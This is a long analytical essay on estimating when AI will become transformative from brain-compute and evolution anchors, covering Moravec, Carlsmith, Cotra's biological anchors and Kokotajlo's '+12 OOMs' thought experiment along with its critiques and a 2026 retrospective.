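Since nobody can calculate how much computing a new ability will take, forecasters have often taken a target from biology. The human brain can do everything a person can do, so they estimate how much computing it does and extend the trend in computing power to the point where a computer does as much. This works only if the brain's work can be counted in operations, if that many operations are enough for a computer with the right programs, and if somebody has found those programs by the time the hardware is affordable.

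### Scaling up from the retina

Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robots could already do something similar to what it does. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, and each signals changes in light from one patch of the image about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore took 10^6 × 10 × 100 = 10^9 instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10^14 instructions per second for the whole brain.

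In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which had roughly a thirtieth of that power and played chess about as well as Kasparov. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But he had no separate measurement of that fraction, so almost any estimate could have passed the check. The result also depends on the program, since later programs need far less computing to play at Kasparov's level.

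Moravec expected cheap machines to have the required power in the 2020s. High-end desktop computers had reached about 1,000 MIPS by the time of his article *Rise of the Robots*, so his forecast required another five orders of magnitude in 20 to 30 years, or tenfold growth every four to six years. He thought intelligence would take longer, and expected machines to start rivalling people by 2050. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, he recalled that an earlier calculation, scaled up by the number of neurons, had given only 10^13 operations per second.

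In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 calculations per second. Computing per dollar was growing at an ever faster rate, so he expected $1,000 to buy that much by around 2020, and the software to take about a decade longer.

Moravec's hardware forecast was quite accurate. Epoch AI's average for AI chips at the end of 2025 works out to about 9 × 10^10 operations per second per dollar at 16-bit precision. At that rate, $1,000 bought 9 × 10^13 operations per second, nearly Moravec's figure for the brain and about a hundredth of Kurzweil's. The comparison is rough, because a 16-bit operation isn't the same as one of Moravec's instructions and the $1,000 doesn't cover the rest of the computer a chip needs to run.

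### How many operations are enough?

The computing power needed to simulate the brain depends greatly on the level of detail. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that simulating it as a network of neurons that send each other electrical pulses, or spikes, would take about 10^18 FLOP/s. They estimated 10^22 for modelling the electrical behaviour within each neuron and about 10^43 for following individual molecules.

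A computer may be able to do what the brain does without copying it. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform the same tasks. He compared this to counting the bricks in an old bridge before building a new one. That many bricks would be enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

Carlsmith's main method adds up the signals between neurons. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires roughly 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses per second. Allowing 1 to 100 FLOP for each gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Computing when each of the 10^11 neurons fires adds a similar amount, at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron. He thinks learning and other kinds of signalling probably don't raise the total much, though he is unsure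 about learning.

Carlsmith repeated Moravec's retina calculation with newer evidence. Besides detecting edges and motion, the retina performs tasks such as anticipating movement and adapting to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the firing of its cells might need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s for the whole retina, at least 10,000 times Moravec's figure. The brain is 10^3 to 10^6 times the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The retina method therefore gives anything from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s for the brain, depending on which retina estimate and scaling factor one uses.

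The brain's energy use puts a rough ceiling on its computation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, and at body temperature erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules or so (Landauer's limit), so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If each useful operation erases at least one bit, this is also the maximum number of operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive, but it is one reason he gives less than a 10 percent chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s to match the brain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough.

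The table shows when $10,000 worth of AI chips would reach some of these figures, starting from 9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at the end of 2025. It uses two growth rates from Epoch AI, one for recent AI chips and one for GPUs between 2006 and 2021.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Year, if tenfold takes 5.8 years | Year, if tenfold takes 8.2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10^15 | 2026 | 2026 |
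| Kurzweil | 10^16 | 2032 | 2034 |
| Carlsmith, top of his main range | 10^17 | 2037 | 2042 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^18 | 2043 | 2051 |
| Carlsmith, under 10% chance of needing more | 10^21 | 2061 | 2075 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^22 | 2066 | 2083 |

Each order of magnitude adds six to eight years, so Carlsmith's main range alone spans 23 to 33 years. The latest dates also require computing per dollar to keep growing past the limit of present chip technology.

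These estimates assume only that a computer could produce the same results as the brain with some number of operations, whether or not the brain does anything like floating-point arithmetic. That assumption is fairly safe, but the estimates are difficult because neuroscientists don't know which details of the brain affect the results. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the worm across a wide range of situations.

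A computer can run short of memory as well as operations. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich didn't have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the connection strengths in his brain simulation, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### Training takes far more than running

Matching the brain's operations per second has not been enough to match its abilities. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020, more than the top of Carlsmith's main range, but nobody had a program that would make it as capable as a person. Moravec and Kurzweil knew that software was a separate problem, and both gave reasons to expect it would be solved.

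Developers produce machine learning software by training a model, which means running it a huge number of times. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, which needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one image but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, therefore estimated the compute needed for training. Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that also employed Carlsmith. TAI stands for transformative AI, which she defined as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Her main formula is

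training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α.

F is the number of operations the model does per subjective second, the time it takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value for F was 10^16, ten times her estimate for the brain, because she expected 2020 designs to be less efficient than the brain. P is the number of parameters, about 3 × 10^14, and K × P^α is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. She took α to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times as many parameters needs about six times as many examples.

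H is the effective horizon length, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. A second may be enough for predicting the next word, but finding out whether a model has become better at learning a new profession could take years. Cotra considered everything from one subjective second to several subjective years plausible, and called this her biggest source of uncertainty. With a horizon of about nine hours, or 32,000 seconds, her median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP implies roughly 10^14 examples.

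She used this formula for four of her six "biological anchors" and took the other two directly from estimates of how much computing brains do. The table shows how much compute each anchor implies with 2020 algorithms.

| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a model learns somewhat less efficiently than a child | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | feedback within seconds or minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
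| Genome | as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, feedback after years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | feedback after months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | training repeats the work of natural selection | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | more than the evolution anchor | not estimated | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP/s by a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to get 10^24 FLOP. She raised this about a thousandfold because models learn from far more data than people do. GPT-3, for example, was trained on about as much text as a person could read in 100 lifetimes. She then ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the amount used to train the game-playing program AlphaStar, and assigned less probability to amounts up to 10^27. If so little were enough, she argued, some company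 would probably have trained a transformative model already. This raised the median to 10^28.

For the evolution anchor, she estimated all the computing done by animals' nervous systems since the first neurons appeared about 600 million years, or 10^16 seconds, ago. She assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode worm, whose nervous system might do 10^4 FLOP/s, and that 10^21 of them were alive at any time. Together they did 10^25 FLOP/s, which over 10^16 seconds comes to 10^41 FLOP.

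Cotra thought there was a 90 percent chance that this much compute, or less, would be enough with the algorithms of 2020. AlphaStar learned a complex strategy game with less computing than evolution did in one second, so training can be far more efficient than natural selection at some tasks. Developers could also use smaller populations and clearer tests of success. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the estimate leaves out the computing needed to simulate the world in which the animals evolve. Simulating text or a simple video game takes little computing, but simulating an ecosystem could take an enormous amount, which makes 10^41 less safe as an upper limit. 10^41 is also more than eight orders of magnitude beyond what a single run could do with a tenth of the world's electricity and the most efficient chips of the present kind, so better algorithms would have to make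 up the difference.

### Turning required compute into dates

Cotra combined the anchors into a single probability distribution over the compute required. For each year, she estimated how much compute the largest AI project could afford and how far better algorithms would have reduced the requirement. The chance that transformative AI is affordable by that year is the share of the adjusted distribution that falls below the amount the project could afford.

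According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of computing would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computing required every two to three years. Spending on one training run would double every two years after 2025 until it reached 1 percent of the largest economy's output. Together, these trends at first provide growth of about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so a tenfold increase in the requirement delays the date by two and a half years. Once spending reaches its ceiling, growth falls to about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and the same increase delays the date by four years.

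Cotra estimated a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and about 78 percent by 2100. She wrote in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux".

One debatable input was the price of computing, which Cotra assumed would fall by six orders of magnitude before levelling off. That is about two more than present chip technology seems to allow, and she considered her price forecasts for the years after 2040 pretty unreliable. *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model?* compares her inputs with those from a forecasting tournament and finds that disagreement about how fast prices will fall explains much of the difference in the resulting dates.

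### Yudkowsky's objection

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about advanced AI, rejected the whole approach in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argued that a brain and a computer program can reach the same result in very different ways, so we can infer little about the resources a program will need from those a brain uses. To convert between them, a forecaster would have to know how efficient the eventual program will be, which depends on discoveries nobody has made yet.

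He also thought the anchors could be adjusted too freely. He estimated that Cotra's proposal would require about ten trillion times as much computing as the single human brain on which earlier forecasts had relied. Her anchors start from figures as far apart as 10^24 and 10^41 FLOP, although all of them describe how the human brain is made.

Defenders replied that the anchors were meant to set an upper bound, not to identify the exact amount. If training a huge model with known methods would eventually work, transformative AI should arrive by the time that becomes affordable, and a better method would only bring it forward. Yudkowsky answered that researchers would predictably find a better method first, so the bound is of little use for predicting the actual date. He expected AI sooner than Cotra did. Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, mentions a not entirely serious bet that Yudkowsky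 had made on 2030 at even odds.

The defenders' reply supports the claim that transformative AI will probably arrive this century, as long as known methods would work at some affordable scale. It gives much weaker support to the median of 2052, which depends on how Cotra divided the probability among the anchors. She said she based that division largely on intuition.

### How the forecast looks in 2026

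Cotra's median now looks too late, mostly because algorithms improved much faster than she assumed. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander 2026) compares her forecast and a 2023 update by Tom Davidson with later data. Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. They were fairly close on spending and computing per dollar, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, while the data suggested 200 percent.

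Cotra had said that algorithmic progress was the part of her model she had researched least. Her main source was a study of image classifiers in which the compute needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She assumed slower progress than that because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative task that no model can do yet.

GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and the median for the medium-horizon anchor is 11 orders of magnitude higher. At 3.6-fold a year, effective compute would grow that much in 20 years. Correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress cuts this to 12 years, and using the full 10.7-fold rate cuts it to 11, which gives 2031. When John Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, he got 2030. These dates assume that recent growth continues, but spending can't keep growing at its recent rate for much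 longer.

The requirement is still uncertain. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, the 5 × 10^26 FLOP used for Grok 4 in 2025 was equivalent to about 10^29 FLOP with 2020 methods. That is ten times the lifetime anchor's median and about a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor's. Cotra associated transformative AI with a rise in world economic growth from about 3 percent a year to about 30 percent, and growth has not risen anything like that much. This counts against the lifetime anchor, though not decisively, because companies may take years to make full use of a new model.

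Alexander thinks the short-horizon anchor is ruled out too, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and a growing share of those that take hours. But Cotra's horizon is the time it takes to get feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a trained model can do. If models trained largely to predict the next word can do work that takes people hours, that is some evidence that short-horizon training can produce more capable models than she expected. The choice among the middle anchors matters less than the growth rate. Alexander reports that using only the medium-horizon anchor barely changes the model's dates.

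Alexander thinks Yudkowsky's objection was partly right. No new approach has made the old measurements irrelevant, and compute has remained a useful way to track progress, although reasoning models changed its pace. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before the 2050s whether the existing approach succeeded early or researchers found a better one, and Alexander considers that reasoning basically right.

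He gives similar credit to the blogger Nostalgebraist, who had argued that Cotra's elaborate model mostly restated the assumption that Moore's law would continue. Moore's law turned out not to be the main problem, but Nostalgebraist had also pointed out how little evidence supported the forecast for algorithms. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, noticed that Cotra had used single values instead of ranges for the rates at which prices fell and algorithms improved. Uncertainty about those rates therefore didn't widen her range of dates, and she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the median forecast of early 2026.

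David Schneider-Joseph made a further criticism in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had estimated how inefficient AI would be relative to the brain by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer in 2000 or 2040, so the estimate contained little information about the algorithms of 2020, which it was supposed to describe.

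Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022. She now works at METR, which measures the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. In March 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 already felt "much too conservative".

Some newer forecasts no longer use the brain to set the target. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Model uses METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute it would take to build an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human programmers. These measurements describe actual AI systems, so forecasters can check them every few months. But forecasters still have to decide how long a task an AI must be able to complete before it can replace a programmer, and how much more compute that will take.

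## What a trillion times more computing would make possible

Forecasts based on the brain or on evolution start with a capability and estimate how much computing it needs. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo (2021) instead started with an amount of computing, about a trillion times what the largest AI projects of 2020 used, and asked what people could build with it. He thought the result would very probably be transformative. The debate about his post shows why it is hard to support claims that some huge amount of computing would be enough.

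### A fairy speeds up every computer

In Kokotajlo's story, a "Compute Fairy" visits Earth in 2016 and makes all computers 10^12 times faster, with memory and data transfer to match. Researchers have until the end of 2020 to use them, working only with the ideas of those years. AlphaStar and GPT-3 each took about 10^23 FLOP to train, so their counterparts in the story use 10^35. On H100 chips, that much arithmetic would use more than 600 years of the world's electricity output at the present rate.

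Kokotajlo, a philosopher, didn't expect anyone to have such computers soon. He wanted to isolate a disagreement with Cotra, whose median estimate of the computing needed for transformative AI was roughly 10^35 FLOP. Her estimate therefore implied a 50 percent chance that a trillion times more computing would be enough. He described five projects to help readers form their own view.

OmegaStar would be a version of AlphaStar with ten million times as many parameters, about as many as the human brain has synapses. Kokotajlo guessed that it would need at most 10^30 FLOP to match AlphaStar at the strategy game StarCraft. Its developers would train it on all 30,000 games in a large online shop, which would take about 3 × 10^34 FLOP at 10^30 FLOP per game. They would use the rest of the computing budget to have it predict text and video, and chat with billions of people.

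Amp(GPT-7) starts with a language model with 10^17 parameters, trained on 10^17 pieces of text, sound and video. Both figures are nearly six orders of magnitude above GPT-3's. Users write a library of instructions for small jobs, such as splitting a question into parts or checking a fact, and combine them into programs that call the model repeatedly. "Amp" is short for amplification, which means getting more out of a model by combining many calls to it. The developers run 50,000 of these programs, keep the best, vary them and repeat.

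Crystal Nights, named after a short story, reruns evolution in a virtual world. Cotra had estimated that repeating natural selection would take 10^41 FLOP, so the project has to be a million times more efficient. Kokotajlo suggested starting with large-brained land animals, making big brains easier to maintain, raising the mutation rate and rewarding creatures with food when they solve puzzles. He thought starting with those animals might save one or two orders of magnitude, so the other shortcuts would have to save four or five.

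In Skunkworks, engineers run simulations that each use a million times more computing than today's, and test 1,000 variations of a design over 1,000 generations. Kokotajlo cites as a precedent a NASA spacecraft whose antennas came from an evolutionary search. A pair of the antennas was 93 percent efficient in tests, compared with 38 percent for a pair a contractor designed conventionally.

Neuromorph begins with a scan of someone's brain. Researchers build a simulated brain that resembles the scan and fill in whatever the scan doesn't show with random but biologically plausible details. Kokotajlo used the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a standard description of a neuron's electrical behaviour, which takes 1.2 million FLOP per neuron per second. Simulating a whole brain therefore takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, or a little under 10^25 FLOP per simulated year. The budget covers ten billion such years, enough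 for 100,000 generations of 100,000 brains each.

### From 90 percent to 80

Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI in this scenario at 90 percent, and said he would have given 99 percent if he had trusted only his own reasoning. To his surprise, most readers who answered his poll agreed. But some people he talked to afterwards were less confident, and he lowered his figure to 80 percent.

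He gave several reasons. Scaling laws might break, so that making language models larger stops improving them. That would probably ruin Amp(GPT-7) and perhaps OmegaStar. Transformative tasks might require training with feedback over long periods, as some of Cotra's anchors assume, and he gave this about a 10 percent chance of defeating all the projects. He set aside another 5 percent for problems he hadn't thought of. Some people also told him to assume that everything is harder than it looks, or to defer to economists and academic AI researchers. He adjusted little or not at all for that, because he thought the biases in the other direction, such as a wish to seem respectable, were probably stronger.

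Kokotajlo's estimate depends on treating the two groups of projects as independent. He gave a 15 percent chance that OmegaStar and Crystal Nights would both fail and a 30 percent chance that the other three would all fail, then multiplied these to get a chance of less than 5 percent that all five would fail. That is correct if the two groups fail for unrelated reasons. But all five projects depend on the assumption that the ideas of 2020 lacked little besides computing. If that is false, the projects will tend to fail together, and the same two figures allow a chance as high as 15 percent that all five fail.

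Kokotajlo raised the probability below 10^35 FLOP in Cotra's distribution from 50 to 80 percent, adding the 30 points in proportion to the probability already there. Cotra's 30th percentile was just after 2040, so about 60 percent of the original 50 points belonged to dates up to then. Those dates therefore gained 18 of the new points, for a total of 48 percent. This moved the median from a little after 2050 to about 2040, before any change in her assumptions about prices or algorithms.

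### Inputs and outcomes

A reviewer commenting under the essay praised it for starting from a fixed budget, since someone who asks only how much computing an imagined AI needs may not notice better uses for the same resources. But the reviewer found the five examples much less convincing, because they "describe inputs, not outcomes". Readers learn how each project would use up 10^35 FLOP, but have to assume that something extraordinary would result. Skunkworks, for instance, amounts to saying that engineers would find more computing useful for simulations, without naming anything they could then build.

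The reviewer tested this by shrinking Amp(GPT-7) to the budget that OpenAI used for GPT-3. The table compares the two searches, counting two operations per parameter for each call to the model.

| | Amp(GPT-7) | The same search with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10^17 | 1.75 × 10^11 |
| Calls to the model in each run | 100 million | about 100,000 |
| Length of a run, at one call per second | about 3 years | about a day |
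| Programs in each generation | 50,000 | 1,600 |
| Generations | 50,000 | 1,600 |
| Computing for the search (FLOP) | 5 × 10^34 | 9 × 10^22 |

Developers could have run the smaller search in 2020, but apparently nobody had. Its numbers also sound large, yet if its 1,600 generations would produce little, a supporter of the larger project needs some reason to think that 50,000 would produce something transformative. The post doesn't explain how the number of generations relates to what the programs can do, so readers can't tell whether 50,000 is enough.

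The budget is also doubtful. Kokotajlo's total counts each call to the model as a single token, which a commenter called an unrealistic lower bound. If a typical call handled 1,000 tokens, the large search would take 5 × 10^37 FLOP, or 500 times what the fairy provides.

The post's one measurable prediction is that GPT-7 would have about a quarter of GPT-3's loss, which is roughly what the simple power law of Kaplan and colleagues gives. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, which includes a minimum loss, no amount of computing could reduce GPT-3's loss by more than about a tenth. GPT-7 might still be far more capable, but then we could infer little about its abilities from the forecast of its loss.

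Kokotajlo replied that he had mainly wanted to draw attention to the most important disagreement about timelines. He had not argued that the projects would succeed, both because he lacked space and time and because he was uneasy about publishing designs for powerful AI. He said he would like to read the more careful post that the reviewer asked for, or one explaining why none of the five projects would work.

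In a later exchange with Carlsmith, Kokotajlo outlined the missing argument. Larger models had been improving along straight trend lines on existing benchmarks and gaining abilities such as learning a task from a few examples, and he expected both to continue. One worry was that this method would have misled people in earlier decades, since someone in 2010 could also have imagined a trillion times more computing and felt sure it would be enough. Kokotajlo answered that forecasters in 2010 had no scaling trends to extrapolate. He conceded that Neuromorph and Skunkworks did poorly on this test. His case is therefore much stronger for OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7), which extend measured trends, than for the other three. He said, however, that he had not yet set out the argument to his satisfaction.

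### From twelve orders of magnitude to six

Nobody expects the full twelve orders of magnitude soon, but the thought experiment also has implications for smaller increases. In the discussion under *Review of Fun with 12 OOMs of Compute*, Kokotajlo explained that he was using the larger number to argue about the next six. He reasoned that if twelve would very probably be enough, six are more likely to be enough than they would be otherwise.

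The reviewers disagreed because, they said, if someone shows that a trillion dollars would pay for a project, we have no reason to become more confident that a million would. Kokotajlo replied that evidence against one hypothesis normally raises the probability of all the others in proportion. Once we no longer believe that AI needs more than twelve additional orders of magnitude of computing, we have to redistribute the probability we had given to that, and some of it should go to the lowest estimates.

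One of the participants answered with a game played with two coins. A player scores 1 if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, the player scores 2 when the second coin is heads and 3 when it is tails. The chances of the three scores start at 50, 25 and 25 percent. If we then see that the second coin is heads, a score of 3 is impossible, but the chance of scoring 1 is still 50 percent because the second coin doesn't affect the first. Dividing the lost 25 percent between the other two scores in proportion to their original chances would wrongly raise the chance of scoring 1 to 67 percent.

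The amount of computing needed for AI could work the same way. Suppose six orders of magnitude will be enough only if a particular new technique works. A demonstration that brute force would succeed with twelve doesn't make the technique more likely to work, so nearly all the probability previously given to amounts above twelve should move to amounts close to twelve.

Kokotajlo accepted that this could happen but thought the resulting distribution implausible. Someone who gives 80 percent to twelve orders of magnitude or fewer, but less than 20 percent to six or fewer, has to believe that a requirement of eleven is much more likely than one of thirteen. He thought nobody knew enough about AI to distinguish so sharply between the two, and that a person at 80 percent for twelve should be at 50 percent or more for nine and at least 25 percent for six. Carlsmith's estimates were about 65 percent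 for twelve and 25 percent for six, although he was forecasting a somewhat different kind of advanced AI.

A smooth distribution is a reasonable default when we know very little. So the 25 percent for six orders of magnitude comes mostly from our ignorance and very little from the five projects, which Kokotajlo himself said provided little evidence either way about that scale.

### The worm that costs three dollars

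In a comment on the post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people could already afford a small version of Neuromorph, using the worm *C. elegans*. Simulating one worm for a day takes

302 neurons × 1.2 × 10^6 FLOP per second × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^13 FLOP.

Running 100 generations of 100 worms multiplies this by 10,000, to about 3 × 10^17 FLOP, which Shah priced at $3. He asked why no one had managed it for a worm if the method would work for a human brain.

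Kokotajlo called Neuromorph the least promising of his five projects, though he still gave it a better than even chance. He said its purpose was to find something competent rather than to copy a particular animal or person, and he doubted that anyone had tried a massive search for settings that merely worked. A worm might be harder to simulate per neuron than a human. Its genes can specify each of its 302 neurons separately, but the human genome is far too small to do that for a hundred billion, so human neurons must follow more general rules.

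Shah wasn't persuaded. He said that even if worms were a hundred times harder, the cost would be only $300, and that researchers had already used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution, to choose settings for a simulated worm. More broadly, he argued that such projects leave many details unspecified, and that people find out which ones are very difficult only by trying.

The history of worm simulation supports Shah on this. In 2004 a Japanese team built a virtual worm that reacted to a poke on the head, but they used machine learning to choose electrical properties that nobody had measured. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, David Dalrymple, who was working on simulating the worm in 2011, wrote that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem was still open in 2020. He gave up his project in 2012, and the problem was still open in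 2025.

The main obstacle has been a lack of data. A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strong the connections are, how each cell stores charge or how these properties change when the worm learns. The older way to measure these properties is to place an electrode on each cell, which researchers can do for only about three cells at once. Newer microscopes can record many neurons in a living worm, and an article in Asterisk argues that this now makes a good simulation possible. But *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience*, in The Transmitter, explains that the existing datasets are too small for a whole-worm model and that the wiring, molecular and activity data came from different animals.

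*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes two advances. A 2024 model called BAAIWorm partly reproduces how the worm uses its senses and moves in a zigzag. Another team trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms, and the best could predict neural activity up to about 20 seconds ahead. But those networks don't model the worm's senses or behaviour. An experiment on 23,433 pairs of neurons also found that signals often travel differently than the wiring suggests, because neurons communicate outside their synapses too. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) still lists incomplete biological data among the main barriers, alongside memory, speed and energy use.

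Whether the worm counts against Neuromorph depends on the standard for success. No simulation behaves like a real worm in most situations. But Kokotajlo suggested a much lower standard, such as wriggling forward, avoiding damage and moving towards food, which simulations have partly met. The worm is therefore better evidence against copying brains accurately than against his search for anything that works.

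A newer experiment raises a different problem for him. *Benchmarking the Connectomes of Caenorhabditis elegans within the Reservoir Computing Framework* (Nichele, 2026) used worm wiring maps as fixed neural networks and trained only a small output stage for various tasks. Networks of the same size with randomised wiring often did better. The results varied a lot with the setup, and worms didn't evolve to do these tasks. But if copied wiring brings no advantage, Neuromorph has much less reason to start with a scan, and becomes a search over neural networks whose neurons take an unusual amount of computing to simulate.

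A demonstration can also look impressive when the biology contributes little to it. After scientists released a map of a male fruit fly's nervous system in 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the demonstrations whose code he could find. Most lacked a full loop from sensing to movement. The program behind the Beat Saber video, in which a fly plays a rhythm game, made little use of what the fly "saw". The video's maker said the program had been trained too heavily on one track and couldn't play others.

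### What more computing does not supply

Every claim of this kind combines an amount of computing, a set of methods, a result and usually a deadline. Kokotajlo was unusually explicit about all four, so his critics could be specific too. But his claim also depends on several things that extra computing can't provide.

Nobody has observed anything near 10^35 FLOP. Kokotajlo noted that the performance of GPT models had followed a steady trend across about five orders of magnitude, so he was extending that trend over more than twice the range anyone had measured. For comparison, successful forecasts of particular test scores have extended one to three orders of magnitude ahead.

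The result is also hard to recognise. Transformative AI is defined by comparison with the Industrial Revolution, which took generations, but the story ends after five years, so its judge would have to predict whether a new system would cause a comparable change. Even on the question about worms, Kokotajlo and Shah considered a bet but didn't agree on terms, and neither was keen to read the literature to find out who was right.

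Searching for the right way to fill in unspecified details can use up any amount of computing. Shah's examples of such details included how to connect the simulated neurons to each other and how to feed in signals from the senses. Suppose there are ten such choices with ten options each. Trying every combination for one simulated year takes ten billion runs, which would use Neuromorph's entire computing budget, and an eleventh choice would require ten times as much. A good search doesn't try every combination, but it needs some way to tell whether one failed brain is closer to working than another. The level of detail matters even more. If neurons need the finer electrical model, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated would take 10^22 FLOP/s, the same budget covers about 300,000 simulated years instead of ten billion.

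The fairy doesn't provide data either. GPT-7 needs 10^17 pieces of it, about 300,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. A billion people each writing 1,000 words a day to a chatbot would take nearly 300 years to write that many words. Recorded video contains far more data than text, but nobody knows whether it would be as useful. Kokotajlo mentioned a shortage of data as one of his unknowns, but expected such problems to delay AI by a couple of years rather than change his answer.

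Engineering has the same problem. A commenter who worked in aerospace said that a lack of good experimental data limited his work on many problems, such as how propellant sloshes in zero gravity. If a simulation's model is wrong, a million times more computing will only calculate that model's consequences more precisely. Engineers would still have to build things, fly them and measure what happens, and faster computers wouldn't speed up that work. Skunkworks would work best where the physics is already well understood, as it was for NASA's antennas.

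### Turning the claim into one that can fail

A claim about a huge amount of computing is testable if it includes a measurable outcome, results at several smaller scales, and a prediction for the next factor of ten. The post has none of these for most of its projects, but someone could add them.

| Project | Outcome to measure | Smaller runs to compare |
|---|---|---|
| OmegaStar | scores on games left out of the training | training on 10, 100 and 1,000 games |
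| Amp(GPT-7) | share of a fixed set of long tasks completed | searches of 10, 100 and 1,000 generations |
| Crystal Nights | share of unfamiliar puzzles that the creatures solve | worlds that run for 1, 10 and 100 times as long |
| Skunkworks | performance of the design once someone builds it | searches over 100, 1,000 and 10,000 designs |
| Neuromorph | difference between simulated and real worm movement | searches over 10,000, 100,000 and a million worms |

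A measurable target already exists for the worm. OpenWorm, a volunteer project, has worked on the simulation since 2011. Its design document *DD002* (2026) defines success as movement within 15 percent of measurements from real worms. The target is modest, and OpenWorm says its standard run of the whole nervous system and body covers only 15 milliseconds of movement, but having a target lets outsiders check whether the simulation has improved.

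Suppose a search over 10,000 simulated worms gives an average error of 60 percent, and an otherwise identical search over 100,000 gives 50 percent. Someone who thinks computing is the obstacle should predict an error of about 40 percent for a million worms, then run that search with the rest of the method unchanged. If the error stays at 50 percent, the obstacle is probably something else, such as missing data.

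Some of these tests are affordable. At September 2026 rental prices for H100s, with the chips running at 40 percent of peak speed, the GPT-3 version of Amp would cost about $200,000 if each call handled only one token. With 1,000 tokens per call it would cost $200 million, so a sensible test would start with far fewer generations.

A flat result is harder to interpret. If success is zero at every scale anyone can afford, the project may be hopeless, or it may be below the threshold at which an ability appears. Supporters can still believe in a threshold, but they have no measured slope from which to calculate where it is. Even a clear upward trend over three orders of magnitude would justify only cautious predictions about the next one or two, not confident ones about the next twelve.

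### What happened by the end of 2026

The largest known training run, Grok 4's, used about 1,700 times as much computing as GPT-3's. If the largest run had stayed on trend since then, the increase by November 2026 would be a little over 10,000-fold, or four of Kokotajlo's twelve orders of magnitude. The true increase may be between these two figures.

With that much computing, AI has begun to solve some of the hardest problems in mathematics. In September 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved a problem about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It proved that a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the fluid moves infinitely fast, according to Quanta Magazine. This was only the second of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to be solved, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*.

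The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, followed soon afterwards. In August, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of its model Claude had tried and failed to prove it, but had raised the share of those zeros known to satisfy it from at least 41.6 percent to at least 67.2 percent. By November, AI had helped to prove the whole conjecture. Training compute that grows fivefold a year increases by only about half in three months, so larger training runs alone are unlikely to explain the progress.

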